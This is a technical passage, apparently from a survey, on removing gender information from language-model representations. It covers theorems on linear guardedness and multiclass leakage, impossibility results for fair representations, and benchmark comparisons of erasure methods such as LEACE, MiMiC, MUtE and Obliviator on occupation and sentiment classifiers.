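The last row of the table is weaker evidence for the manifold hypothesis than it seems, because this version of the method removes the limit on how far each vector can move as well as the restriction on direction. It sets the size of each step by multiplying the vector's component along the chosen direction by 29.31, the average factor in MANCE++. In MANCE++, the distance limit allows large factors only for small components. Applying 29.31 to every vector can produce much larger moves, which could account for some of the damage.

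MANCE++ also takes much more computation than linear erasure. On one language model's representations of the biographies, it took about eight minutes on a fast graphics processor, while LEACE took under four seconds. Editing a new biography then requires a search for its nearest neighbours among the stored vectors, whereas LEACE only applies a fixed formula.

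## What the proofs guarantee for multiclass predictions

Linear guardedness limits what a linear predictor can learn about gender from the vectors, but a recruiter sees only the occupations that a classifier predicts from them. Those predictions could still reveal gender, because picking the class with the highest score is not a linear operation. They couldn't reveal it if no method, linear or not, could recover gender from the vectors.

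### A leak through three classes

Suppose each vector is a single number. Half of group A is at −2 and half at 2, while everyone in group B is at 0, and the groups are equally large. Both means are 0, so by the equal-means theorem the vectors have linear guardedness. A linear classifier with the classes "left", "middle" and "right" could use these scores:

| Vector x | Group | Left: −x − 1 | Middle: 0 | Right: x − 1 | Prediction |
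|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | A | 1 | 0 | −3 | left |
| 0 | B | −1 | 0 | −1 | middle |
| 2 | A | −3 | 0 | 1 | right |

The predictions reveal everyone's group, and the demographic parity difference is 2, the highest possible value. Yet the average scores are the same in both groups; the score for "left", for example, averages −1 in each. *LEACE* proves that linear guardedness is equivalent to every linear score having the same average across groups, but the proof doesn't cover the decisions a classifier bases on those scores.

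Two-class predictions can also leak information about group membership, even when the groups have equal means. Suppose two groups are the same size, and a classifier predicts "high" for numbers above 1 and "low" for the rest. If half of group A and nobody in group B is above 1, someone who guesses A for "high" and B for "low" will be right 75% of the time, compared with 50% without the predictions. A guarantee for two-class predictions therefore needs a stronger assumption than equal means.

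### The two-class theorem

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, prove such a guarantee under these assumptions:

- The protected attribute has two values, and the classifier has two classes.
- The classifier is linear and outputs only the winning class, without a probability.
- No vector lies exactly on the classifier's boundary.
- The vectors are guarded against "discretised" linear predictors of the attribute. Such a predictor draws a linear boundary, names one group on each side (or the same group on both), and always gives the group it names the same probability, δ.

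"Guarded" here means that the best discretised predictor beats the best constant one by less than ε in average log loss. If this holds, the theorem guarantees that a discretised predictor seeing only the predicted class also beats the best constant one by less than ε.

The proof uses the fact that such a predictor can only assign a different group to each class or the same group to both. The class depends only on which side of a linear boundary the vector lies, so either way the predictor is a discretised linear predictor of the attribute from the vector. The fourth assumption therefore limits its gain to less than ε.

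The example with the cut-off at 1 violates the fourth assumption. When δ is fixed and above ½, the loss depends only on how often the predictor names the right group, and the gain over a constant guess is

(accuracy − share of the larger group) × log(δ / (1 − δ))

The gain is zero only if no linear cut-off identifies the group more accurately than always guessing the larger group. Equal means don't ensure this. In the example, the cut-off at 1 is 75% accurate. The theorem and the example are compatible because they use different definitions of guardedness.

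Ravfogel and colleagues also state a version in terms of accuracy. If the groups are equally large and no linear predictor of the attribute reaches an accuracy of ½ + ε, the demographic parity difference of any two-class linear classifier is at most 4ε. To prove this, they use the classifier's output as a guess about the group. That guess has an accuracy of ½ plus half the difference between the groups' prediction rates, so a large difference would contradict the assumption. In the example, the best accuracy is 75% and the limit is 1, which the classifier with a cut-off at 1 reaches exactly. The result holds even if one class is mostly women and the other mostly men, as long as the groups are equally large overall.

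The accuracy condition is much stricter than requiring equal means. If the two groups are equally large and no linear cut-off can tell them apart with more than 50% accuracy, a theorem by Cramér and Wold implies that their distributions are identical. A classifier using these representations would then predict each class at the same rate for both groups, however many classes there are. In practice, an edit only comes close to meeting this condition, so the number of classes matters.

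### More classes can reveal more

Suppose 27 evenly spaced clusters on a line alternate between two groups, with 14 for group A and 13 for group B. If the groups are equally large and each is spread evenly over its clusters, their means are equal. The best single cut-off identifies the group only 53.6% of the time, and a two-class linear classifier can have a demographic parity difference of at most 0.14. But a linear classifier with 27 classes can give each cluster its own label, so its predictions reveal everyone's group.

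Ravfogel and colleagues prove a general form of this result. They assume that flat boundaries divide the space into regions, that each region contains members of only one group, and that no vector lies on a boundary. A linear classifier with one class per region can then reveal the group completely, even if the vectors are perfectly guarded against ordinary linear predictors.

The proof constructs this classifier. Let boundary k consist of the points where θ_k · x = 0. The weights for class j are

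w_j = Σ_k s_jk θ_k

where s_jk is 1 or −1, depending on which side of boundary k region j lies. For a vector in region j, every term in the score for class j is positive. Any other class has the wrong sign for at least one boundary, so its score is lower.

For example, suppose the vectors have two numbers, with women in the top-right and bottom-left quadrants and men in the other two. The four classes have the weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), so the axes are the boundaries between them. A woman at (3, 1) gets the scores 4, −2, −4 and 2, so the classifier picks the first class, which contains only women.

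With more than two classes, a linear last layer can recover information hidden from linear predictors, contrary to an argument in earlier work, including the 2020 paper on INLP. The boundary between any two classes is linear, but several boundaries can together enclose the region for one class. The predicted class then reveals a combination of facts that no single linear boundary captures.

To test this on real vectors, the researchers used R-LACE to erase gender from BERT's vectors for the biographies. They then trained two linear models together. The first assigned each vector one of a fixed number of labels, and the second predicted gender from the label alone. With four to eight labels, the pair recovered almost all the gender information.

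Those labels were unrelated to occupations because they were chosen during training to expose gender. The experiment proves that leaky multiclass classifiers exist for these vectors, but not that training on occupations produces one. In a separate test with 15 random pairs of occupations, classifiers trained to distinguish the occupations in each pair leaked much less gender information than two-class classifiers built to reveal gender. The paper reports no such comparison for all 28 occupations.

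### Linear edits after retraining

Linear erasure can't guarantee equal multiclass predictions. Holstege and colleagues prove that many linear methods give identical results if one refits a linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

Their theorem concerns two projections, P_A and P_B, that remove the same directions but move the vectors to different places. A vector x differs from P_A x only by a part that both projections remove, so applying P_B to either gives the same result. The same is true with the projections swapped:

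P_B x = P_B P_A x and P_A x = P_A P_B x

Each edited vector can therefore be converted into the other by a matrix. The weights can be converted too. If a classifier uses weights w after the first edit, the weights P_Aᵀw give the same score after the second:

w · P_A x = (P_Aᵀw) · P_B x

Both classifiers thus choose from the same set of scoring rules and minimise the same loss. The theorem assumes that this loss has a unique minimum, so they must make the same predictions. The theorem covers a classifier with one list of weights, but the same conversion works for 28 lists.

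For an attribute with two values, mean projection, SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE all remove only the line between the group means. If researchers fit all four to the same data and refit an unregularised linear classifier after each, the classifiers must have the same accuracy and TPR gaps. This is true even in the most skewed version of the biographies, where LEACE removed most of the task covariance. Any benchmark difference between the methods must come from something else, such as a penalty on the weights or training that stopped before the loss reached its minimum.

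The earlier two-dimensional example shows why a penalty matters. Orthogonal projection turned (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂), LEACE turned it into (x₂, x₂), and SPLINCE turned it into (2x₂, x₂). Suppose the best score for some class is 6x₂. The smallest weights that produce this score, and the sums of their squares, are:

| Edit | Smallest weights | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | (0, 6) | 36 |
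| LEACE | (3, 3) | 18 |
| SPLINCE | (2.4, 1.2) | 7.2 |

A penalty on squared weights would shrink this score most after orthogonal projection and least after SPLINCE. Holstege and colleagues expected SPLINCE to have an advantage in such cases, and they used this kind of penalty in their classification experiments. The equivalence also fails when the classifier is frozen.

The theorem doesn't cover every method. INLP usually removes many more directions, and the direction that R-LACE learns may differ from the line between the means. Mean matching and MiMiC apply a different map to each group, and nonlinear methods aren't projections, so these methods could do better or worse than LEACE after retraining.

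### Perfect erasure and equal true positive rates

Perfect erasure, which leaves the vectors independent of gender, guarantees a demographic parity difference of zero for any classifier that uses only the edited vectors. It doesn't guarantee equal true positive rates, and it can create a gap in them where there was none.

Suppose 30% of women and 10% of men are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. A perfect classifier has no TPR gaps, but it predicts "nurse" three times as often for women as for men. After perfect erasure, the classifier must predict "nurse" equally often for both. If that rate is 30%, it can still label every woman correctly, but it must label 30 of every 100 men as nurses when only 10 are. It therefore misclassifies at least 20 of the 90 male surgeons. The TPR for surgeons is then 1 for women and at most 0.78 for men, a gap of at least 0.22.

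Other rates also create gaps. The table shows the best possible results if there are as many women as men.

| Share predicted "nurse" | Accuracy | TPR gap, nurses | TPR gap, surgeons | RMS TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 90% | −0.33 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 90% | −0.67 | 0 | 0.47 |

Accuracy is the same in each row, so training for accuracy alone wouldn't favour the row with the smallest gaps. The loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, note that when group and class are correlated, any classifier that satisfies demographic parity must make errors in proportion to the correlation. Here the minimum error is 10%, half the 20-point difference between the groups' shares of nurses.

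A classifier could avoid both kinds of inequality only by ignoring occupation. Let t be the share of nurses that it labels "nurse" and f the share of surgeons that it labels "nurse". If it has no TPR gaps, t and f are the same for women and men. Equal prediction rates then require

0.3t + 0.7f = 0.1t + 0.9f

which is true only if t = f, so a real nurse is no more likely than a surgeon to get the label "nurse".

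With more than two occupations, the conflict may affect only some of them. Suppose half of each group are accountants, but the groups differ in their mix of nurses and surgeons. A classifier that labels every accountant correctly and everyone else a surgeon would have no TPR gaps and a demographic parity difference of zero, but it would mislabel every nurse.

The autoencoder guarantee doesn't resolve the conflict, because it only maximises the information that remains once the code is independent of gender. The ideal-distribution conditions avoid the conflict because they target equal true positive rates directly and allow gender to remain detectable.

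Real occupation classifiers already make mistakes and have TPR gaps, so removing some gender information may still narrow those gaps. But removing information doesn't always narrow them. Lechner and colleagues prove that deleting the same feature can make the most accurate classifier either more or less fair, depending on which other features remain. This can happen even if the feature is uncorrelated with both group and class. However, deleting a feature can never make the least fair classifier someone could build even less fair, because it only reduces their options.

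### The 2018 argument for all three criteria

In an appendix to their study of tweets, Elazar and Goldberg argue more optimistically that a classifier whose vectors contain no information about the protected attribute satisfies three fairness criteria: demographic parity, equality of odds, and equality of opportunity. Equality of odds requires that, among people with the same true class, each prediction be equally common in both groups. Equality of opportunity requires this for only one of the true classes.

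The proof of demographic parity is sound, but the step to equality of odds assumes that the groups have the same mix of classes. In the sentiment task, half of the tweets in each dialect would have to be happy. Elazar and Goldberg's balanced data meet this condition, but their skewed data don't, and neither do the biographies or the example with nurses and surgeons.

The step fails even when the condition holds. If half of each dialect's tweets are happy, the overall rate of "happy" predictions is the average of the rates for truly happy and truly sad tweets. Erasure makes this average the same in both dialects. The proof then concludes that the two rates must match separately, but they need not:

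| Share predicted "happy" | First dialect | Second dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Truly happy tweets | 90% | 60% |
| Truly sad tweets | 10% | 40% |
| All tweets | 50% | 50% |

This can happen even when erasure is perfect. Suppose each edited vector is a single number, 1 or 0, and each value occurs in half of the tweets in each dialect, so the number can't be used to predict dialect. It could still match the true sentiment of 90% of tweets in one dialect and only 60% in the other, perhaps because the encoder was trained mostly on the first. A classifier that predicts sentiment from this number would have a TPR gap of 30 percentage points.

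Equality of odds would follow if the vectors revealed nothing about dialect among tweets with the same true sentiment. For the biographies, the vectors of women and men would need the same distribution within each of the 28 occupations. No classifier, linear or not, could then have a TPR gap. The vectors could still reveal gender through occupation. Training each of INLP's gender classifiers on a single occupation is a step towards this condition, as is TC-LEACE, but both target only linear predictors.

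### Representations for arbitrary tasks

Lechner and colleagues prove that representations cannot guarantee fair results from every classifier trained on them unless the representations are almost useless. Some researchers had hoped for this guarantee, rather than one limited to a single classifier, so that a regulator or data provider could publish representations once for anyone to use.

The proofs start with demographic parity. If a classifier doesn't always give the same answer, there is a population in which all the women get one answer and all the men get another. For example, a job might attract only women whom the classifier labels "nurse" and only men whom it labels "surgeon". The classifier violates demographic parity as much as possible for those applicants, whatever its results for the population the designer studied. A representation can therefore guarantee demographic parity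 for all populations only if every classifier built on it always gives the same answer.

Their main theorem concerns equality of odds and applies even if the population never changes. It considers two different two-class tasks, at least one of which has different shares of positive cases in the two groups. No representation can meet all of these conditions:

- Every classifier built on it satisfies equality of odds for the first task.
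- Every classifier built on it satisfies equality of odds for the second task.
- A perfectly accurate classifier is possible for each task.

The proof uses the perfect classifier for each task as a possible classifier for the other. Suppose the first task is to identify nurses, and the second is to identify Spanish speakers, who make up 20% of every combination of gender and occupation. Someone could use the perfect nurse classifier's output to decide who speaks Spanish. Among Spanish speakers, it would select 30% of the women and 10% of the men, which violates equality of odds. Blocking this classifier would also make it impossible to identify nurses perfectly.

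The theorem needs one more exception than it states. A representation can meet all three conditions if the second task is the first with its labels swapped, such as identifying surgeons instead of nurses when everyone is one or the other. An earlier claim in the paper does exclude swapped labels.

The first two conditions are also very demanding because they cover every possible classifier, including one designed to discriminate. Lechner and colleagues distinguish this from the weaker requirement that the most accurate classifiers be fair. The theorem doesn't rule out representations that meet the weaker requirement for several tasks.

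It also doesn't rule out a representation that is fair for one known task. In the extreme case, the representation could consist only of each person's true occupation. Every classifier built on it would treat female and male nurses identically, and one of those classifiers would be perfectly accurate. Equal TPRs and high accuracy are therefore compatible for a single task, although nobody can compute this representation for new biographies, since occupation is what the classifier has to predict.

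Lechner and colleagues also accept that a designer who knows the population can achieve demographic parity. They attribute the positive results in earlier papers to this kind of knowledge. The designers in those papers had data from the population on which they measured fairness and, for criteria that depend on the true class, its labels as well. An edit fitted to labelled biographies and tested on others from the same collection also has both the data and the labels. A recruiter whose applicants differ from the people in that collection would need to measure the gaps again.

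## Benchmarks that retrain the classifier on edited representations

To test an edit, researchers usually edit the vectors for all the biographies and train a new occupation classifier on the edited training vectors. They then compare its accuracy and RMS TPR gap on the test set with those of a classifier trained on unedited vectors.

The INLP study established this procedure for the biographies in 2020 and found that erasure narrowed the gaps but moderately reduced accuracy. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues reported that LEACE also reduced gender bias in BERT's vectors. Later benchmarks test whether more elaborate edits work better.

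### LEACE, mean matching and MiMiC

Singh and colleagues tested LEACE, mean matching and MiMiC on vectors from three language models. After each edit, they trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict occupation. They also tested a post-processing method by Xian and colleagues, which adjusts a classifier's predictions instead of its input. The post-processing method did not converge for Llama 2. Each cell of the table gives accuracy, followed by the RMS TPR gap.

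| Remedy | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9%, 0.155 | 67.6%, 0.168 | 78.6%, 0.143 |
| LEACE | 79.7%, 0.137 | 67.0%, 0.093 | 79.5%, 0.133 |
| Mean matching | 79.7%, 0.141 | 67.0%, 0.094 | 79.7%, 0.139 |
| MiMiC | 78.5%, 0.093 | 66.0%, 0.070 | 78.3%, 0.085 |
| Post-processing | 74.2%, 0.146 | 62.7%, 0.112 | – |

MiMiC has the smallest gap on all three models. It cuts the gap by about 40% on BERT and Llama 2 and by 58% on GPT-2, and it lowers accuracy by at most 1.6 points. LEACE lowers accuracy even less, but it cuts the gap by only 12% on BERT and 7% on Llama 2.

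LEACE and mean matching get similar results, as expected, since both make the group means equal but leave differences in spread. MiMiC also matches the covariances, which can help even though the retrained classifier is linear. Suppose the classifier predicts "surgeon" when a score is above 0, and that female and male surgeons both average 1. If the scores are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 2 for the women and 1 for the men, the classifier correctly classifies 69% of the women and 84% of the men. Making the two spreads equal would remove this gap. MiMiC equalises the spread across all occupations together, not within each one, so it can reduce such gaps but may not remove them.

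Matching covariances helps more on some language models than on others. On GPT-2, mean matching alone achieves about three quarters of MiMiC's improvement. On BERT it achieves less than a quarter, and on Llama 2 only 7%. The paper doesn't explain why GPT-2 is different. An organisation using vectors like GPT-2's might reasonably choose LEACE, which doesn't require each person's gender, but with BERT or Llama 2 that choice would lose most of MiMiC's improvement.

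The table has no margins of error, so small differences in it mean little. When other researchers repeated the evaluation of a classifier on unedited BERT vectors, the gap varied by 0.006 to 0.009. The difference of 0.004 between LEACE and mean matching on BERT is smaller than that variation, and LEACE's improvement of 0.010 on Llama 2 is only slightly larger. MiMiC's improvements of 0.058 to 0.098 are much larger.

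In the class-by-class comparison by Sharma and colleagues, their ideal-distribution edit only matches MiMiC's gaps for many occupations. The comparison therefore gives no reason to prefer their edit to MiMiC, which is simpler.

### Nonlinear methods on the biographies

Saillenfest and Lemberger tested LEOPARD in 2025, and Saillenfest tested MUtE in 2026. Both studies used BERT's vectors and retrained a neural network instead of a logistic regression. They also included their own versions of FaRM and KRaM, which edit each vector with a four-layer neural network. The demographic parity difference in the table is summed over the 28 occupations.

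| Year of test | Edit | Accuracy | RMS TPR gap | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | None | 79.5% | 0.156 | 0.57 |
| 2025 | FaRM | 55.6% | 0.073 | 0.33 |
| 2025 | KRaM | 51.4% | 0.065 | 0.28 |
| 2025 | LEOPARD, 350 dimensions | 72.7% | 0.104 | 0.43 |
| 2025 | LEOPARD, 250 dimensions | 70.1% | 0.106 | 0.40 |
| 2025 | LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 0.082 | 0.29 |
| 2026 | None | 80.0% | 0.164 | 0.572 |
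| 2026 | FaRM | 55.4% | 0.082 | 0.314 |
| 2026 | KRaM | 51.2% | 0.056 | 0.285 |
| 2026 | MUtE | 70.2% | 0.091 | 0.391 |

KRaM has the smallest gap in both tests, but the classifier mislabels nearly half the biographies when it is used. With MUtE, the classifier's accuracy is 19 points higher than with KRaM, but the gap is 0.035 larger.

With LEOPARD, removing more information doesn't always narrow the gaps. Reducing the number of dimensions from 350 to 250 lowers accuracy by 2.6 points and leaves the RMS gap about the same, although it reduces the demographic parity difference. Going down to 50 dimensions narrows the RMS gap to 0.082 but lowers accuracy by another 16 points.

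At about 70% accuracy, MUtE has a gap of 0.091 and LEOPARD has a gap of 0.106. MUtE may have a real advantage because it can reshape the vectors, while LEOPARD can only delete directions. However, results also differ between the two tests for methods they share. FaRM's gap was 0.073 in the 2025 test and 0.082 in the 2026 test, while KRaM's was 0.065 and then 0.056. The reported margins of error for these gaps are only 0.003 or 0.004, so they don't capture some of the variation from refitting the edit. The 0.015 difference between LEOPARD and MUtE is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

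### Smaller gaps from worse predictions

A classifier can reduce its gaps just by becoming less accurate. Suppose someone takes the classifier trained on unedited vectors and replaces a random half of its predictions with "professor", the most common occupation. This would halve every TPR gap, on average, and so halve the RMS. It would also halve the demographic parity difference. Accuracy would fall to halfway between its original value and 30%, the share of professors.

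This gives a minimum standard for any edit. If s is the edited classifier's RMS gap divided by the unedited classifier's, random "professor" answers could produce the same gap with an accuracy of

s × unedited accuracy + (1 − s) × 30%

The table applies this formula to the BERT results, comparing each remedy with the unedited classifier in the same test. It uses the 2026 figures for FaRM and KRaM.

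| Remedy | Accuracy | Accuracy of random "professor" answers with the same gap |
|---|---|---|
| MiMiC | 78.5% | 59.9% |
| MUtE | 70.2% | 57.7% |
| LEOPARD, 350 dimensions | 72.7% | 63.0% |
| LEACE | 79.7% | 74.1% |
| KRaM | 51.2% | 47.1% |
| FaRM | 55.4% | 55.0% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Post-processing | 74.2% | 77.0% |

MiMiC does best by this standard, at 18.6 points above the random method, followed by MUtE at 12.5 points above. FaRM is barely above the random method, which would also have a lower demographic parity difference at the same gap (0.286, compared with FaRM's 0.314). LEOPARD with 50 dimensions and the post-processing method on BERT both do worse than the random method.

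FaRM removes most of the gender information from the vectors themselves, which random answers can't do. That could be worthwhile if the goal is privacy, but FaRM's small gap on the biographies is no evidence that it makes the occupation classifier fairer.

### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues report the smallest RMS gap for any edit of BERT's vectors. Obviliator cut the gap from 0.157 to 0.046 on BERT's vectors, and from 0.152 to 0.066 on vectors from DeepSeek-LLM-7B. These results are hard to judge because the paper doesn't report accuracy alongside them. Replacing a random share of the classifier's answers with "professor" could also reduce the gap from 0.157 to 0.046, but with an accuracy of about 45%.

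In the Obliviator tests, the average demographic parity difference for BERT falls from 0.0204 before the edit to 0.0147 after it. These averages correspond to sums of 0.571 and 0.412. The first sum matches that of the unedited classifiers in the LEOPARD and MUtE tests, and the second is close to the results for MUtE and for LEOPARD with 250 dimensions. So Obliviator has about the same demographic parity difference as those methods, but a much smaller TPR gap.

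As with MUtE, the predictions still contain some information about gender. Someone who saw only the predictions could guess gender correctly at least 56.6% of the time, compared with 53.7% by always guessing "man".

Obliviator's accuracy depends on the language model and on whether the method uses occupation labels during the edit. Akbari and colleagues found that accuracy fell only mildly as erasure became complete when they used DeepSeek's vectors and occupation labels. They conclude that the conflict between hiding gender and predicting occupation partly reflects how a particular model mixes gender and occupation information, rather than an unavoidable link between them in the real world. This would suggest that much of the gender information in biographies is unnecessary for recognising the occupation.

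Simai and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy when they ran Obliviator themselves. On DeepSeek's vectors, when a gender probe's accuracy was around 57%, occupation accuracy was at most about 70%, compared with 84.8% for unedited vectors. It therefore remains uncertain how much erasing gender from these vectors reduces occupation accuracy.

### The conditional autoencoder

Simai and colleagues compared their autoencoder with Obliviator at similar levels of leakage. They trained one neural network to predict gender from the edited vectors and another to predict occupation. The table gives approximate accuracies, with a range for Obliviator because the researchers tested it with and without occupation labels, which the autoencoder doesn't use.

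| Language model | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy, autoencoder | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The autoencoder preserves more occupation information in every row. For BERT, this also holds with another type of nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine, which predicted gender with 54.3% accuracy and occupation with 75.4%. LLaMA's 81% is less impressive than it looks, because gender accuracy is still about 9 points above chance.

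The published figures may be somewhat optimistic because, for each method, Simai and colleagues trained five versions and reported the one with the best balance between occupation accuracy and gender accuracy. The autoencoder's results also depend on when training stops. Between 200 and 500 passes through the BERT data, gender accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.7% and occupation accuracy fell from 76.3% to 72.3%.

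The 74% figure for BERT shows how much occupation information survives when gender is hard to predict, but not whether the classifier recognises female and male surgeons equally well. Even perfect erasure can leave TPR gaps, and Simai and colleagues acknowledge that erasure does not guarantee fairness. They report no RMS gap for an occupation classifier retrained on the codes, and their fairness scores for erasure are for the DIAL tweets.

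They also converted every biography's vector to the same gender and trained a new occupation classifier on the results. Of the autoencoder experiments, this is the closest to the MiMiC test. With BERT, accuracy was 80.5% on unedited vectors, 80.0% when all were converted to male and 79.9% when all were converted to female. Accuracy also fell by less than a percentage point with DeepSeek and LLaMA. The paper doesn't report the TPR gaps of these retrained classifiers.

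The converted vectors' 80% accuracy may come from weaker erasure. Once the target gender is fixed, a converted vector depends only on the autoencoder's code, so it can't contain more information about occupation than the code does. Codes that hid gender well gave only about 74% accuracy, so the conversion test probably used codes that retained more information, possibly including more about gender. Only measuring the gaps could show whether the higher accuracy came with less fairness.

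### MiMiC compared with MUtE

For BERT, the simpler method, MiMiC, seems to do better than MUtE on the published scores. MiMiC's gap is 0.093 at 78.5% accuracy, and MUtE's is 0.091 at 70.2%. The difference in gap is negligible, but MUtE's accuracy is 8.3 points lower, which would mean about 8,200 more errors on its test set of 98,344 biographies.

MiMiC and MUtE can't be firmly ranked because they were tested with different classifiers. MiMiC's score comes from logistic regression, while MUtE's comes from a neural network, a more flexible classifier. A neural network might find differences that remain after MiMiC matches the means and covariances, so MiMiC's gap could be larger if it were tested with one.

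The researchers also prepared the biographies separately, so the people in the training and test sets may differ between studies. This could change the RMS, because the gaps for rare occupations are uncertain.

These differences are less likely to explain all of MUtE's lost accuracy, because the two classifiers were almost equally accurate without an edit (79.9% and 80.0%). MUtE probably loses more because it is designed to hide gender from nonlinear probes as well, which MiMiC is not guaranteed to do. Someone who needs that protection might accept the loss, but the existing scores give no reason to choose MUtE over MiMiC only to shrink TPR gaps.

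The missing experiment would fit LEACE, MiMiC, LEOPARD, MUtE and the autoencoder to the same biographies, retrain both a linear and a nonlinear classifier after each edit, and report accuracy, the RMS gap and demographic parity for every combination. Saillenfest included LEACE in the MUtE paper's tests of erasure, but the paper's table of retrained occupation classifiers omits both LEACE and MiMiC.

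### The DIAL tweets

The nonlinear methods rank differently on the sentiment task for the DIAL tweets. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) and Saillenfest (2026) used the same balanced version of the data. The vectors came from DeepMoji, an encoder that other researchers had trained further to recognise sentiment.

| Year of test | Edit | Accuracy | RMS TPR gap | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
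| 2025 | None | 75.8% | 0.150 | 0.258 |
| 2025 | FaRM | 73.9% | 0.071 | 0.060 |
| 2025 | KRaM | 73.9% | 0.066 | 0.039 |
| 2025 | LEOPARD, 75 dimensions | 73.5% | 0.101 | 0.122 |
| 2025 | LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 71.8% | 0.069 | 0.071 |
| 2025 | LEOPARD, 15 dimensions | 70.2% | 0.051 | 0.069 |
| 2026 | None | 75.8% | 0.156 | 0.269 |
| 2026 | FaRM | 73.3% | 0.079 | 0.061 |
| 2026 | KRaM | 73.1% | 0.084 | 0.006 |
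| 2026 | MUtE | 71.0% | 0.094 | 0.086 |

FaRM and KRaM lower accuracy by more than 20 points on the biographies but by less than 3 points on DIAL, where they also beat MUtE on all three measures. Worse predictions alone don't explain FaRM's success on DIAL, because replacing randomly chosen predictions with "happy" would match its 2026 gap only at an accuracy of about 63%, compared with FaRM's 73.3%.

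The results probably differ partly because sentiment and dialect are uncorrelated in the balanced tweets, so hiding dialect needn't remove much information about sentiment. In the biographies, by contrast, gender and occupation are correlated. The sentiment training may also have made sentiment information easier to preserve. Whatever the reason, a good result on the two sentiment classes doesn't reliably predict how a method will perform on 28 occupations.

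LEOPARD with 50 dimensions also scores better than MUtE on all three measures, although the two come from different years. A more flexible edit is therefore not always better, even when the retrained classifier is a neural network.

The autoencoder's fairness scores come from BERT's vectors and a different version of the sentiment data, in which about 37% of the tweets are in African-American English. Its sentiment accuracy was roughly 70% at an RMS gap of about 0.04 and roughly 71% at a gap of about 0.095. At the smaller gap, Obliviator barely reached 60% without sentiment labels, and with them it never got the gap that low.

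The results for demographic parity are similar. At an average difference of about 0.03 per class, or 0.06 on the scale in the table, the autoencoder's accuracy was roughly 69%, while Obliviator's was about 60% without sentiment labels and 67% with them. These results favour the autoencoder over Obliviator, but they don't establish whether it beats MUtE or LEOPARD, which researchers tested on different vectors.

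Akbari and colleagues also tested Obliviator on the mention task, where the classifier predicts whether a tweet addressed another user. The RMS gap fell from 0.211 to 0.042, and the average demographic parity difference fell from 0.219 to 0.006. Obliviator came much closer to demographic parity on this dataset, where both the dialects and the task labels are evenly split, than on the biographies.

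### Computing time and gender labels

Training the nonlinear methods takes minutes on a dataset the size of the biographies. Akbari and colleagues needed about 8 minutes to erase gender from BERT's vectors with Obliviator, or 12 with occupation labels. FaRM took between 5 and 9 minutes and KRaM between 38 and 55, depending on the number of texts processed at a time. On a different processor, Simai and colleagues estimated 9 minutes for the autoencoder and 25 for Obliviator. LEACE and MiMiC are simpler to run, but an organisation that fits an edit once will usually care more about the lost accuracy than the computing time.

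Speed can matter more when the classifier is in use. MUtE applies 70 rounds of changes to each biography, and took 18.7 seconds to edit the test set. Saillenfest trained a small neural network to imitate the finished edit, which cut the time to 2.1 seconds. The occupation classifier, which had been trained on MUtE's own output, was 71.9% accurate on the network's vectors and had an RMS gap of 0.089. Both figures are slightly better than with MUtE, although the demographic parity difference rose from 0.391 to 0.413.

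All the edits in these benchmarks need a gender or dialect label for each training text. Many organisations don't have these labels or may not be allowed to collect them. In June 2026, Shao and colleagues introduced H-SAL, a form of erasure that works without protected labels. Their Stack Exchange task has only two classes, so it doesn't show how well H-SAL would work with 28 occupations.

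## Tests with a frozen classifier or counterfactual training data

Many organisations can't retrain the classifier they use, so it can't adapt to edited representations. Holstege and colleagues note that retraining even the last layer of a language model is usually infeasible because it takes too much computing power or data.

Leaving a classifier frozen can limit what a correction achieves. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a correction for frozen image classifiers. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, it raised accuracy for the group classified least accurately from 43.4% to 53.8%. A method that retrains the last layer using group labels reaches 88.3%.

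Counterfactual training data avoids part of the problem. Someone still has to train a classifier, but nobody has to edit new biographies.

### MiMiC and mean matching with a frozen classifier

Simai and colleagues trained two neural networks on unedited vectors, one to predict occupation and one to predict gender, and then froze both networks. They converted the women's vectors to male ones with mean matching, MiMiC or their own autoencoder, and did not change the men's vectors. Each cell of the table gives the frozen occupation classifier's accuracy, followed by its RMS TPR gap.

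| Edit | BERT | DeepSeek-LLM-7B | LLaMA-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5%, not reported | 84.8%, not reported | 83.4%, not reported |
| Mean matching | 78.2%, 0.109 | 84.2%, 0.115 | 82.3%, 0.100 |
| MiMiC | 74.0%, 0.154 | 78.1%, 0.178 | 77.1%, 0.141 |
| Autoencoder | 78.2%, 0.105 | 83.7%, 0.110 | 81.8%, 0.097 |

MiMiC has the largest gaps and the lowest accuracy on all three models here, although it had the smallest gaps when Singh and colleagues retrained the classifier. Mean matching, the simplest edit, has gaps only 0.003 to 0.005 larger than the autoencoder's and is slightly more accurate on DeepSeek and LLaMA. The table has no margins of error, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

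The table omits the unedited gaps, so it can't show how much any edit helped. The nearest substitutes come from Akbari and colleagues, who prepared their vectors the same way and found unedited gaps of 0.157 for BERT and 0.152 for DeepSeek. If those figures apply here, mean matching and the autoencoder cut the gap by a quarter to a third, while MiMiC left it about the same on BERT and widened it on DeepSeek.

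Simai and colleagues explain that MiMiC often makes the vectors less compatible with the frozen classifier. A linear classifier shows how this could happen. Mean matching adds the same vector to every woman's representation, so every woman's score for "surgeon" changes by the same amount, as if the classifier had a different constant, b_k, for women. MiMiC also stretches and squeezes the women's vectors, which is equivalent to using different classifier weights for women.

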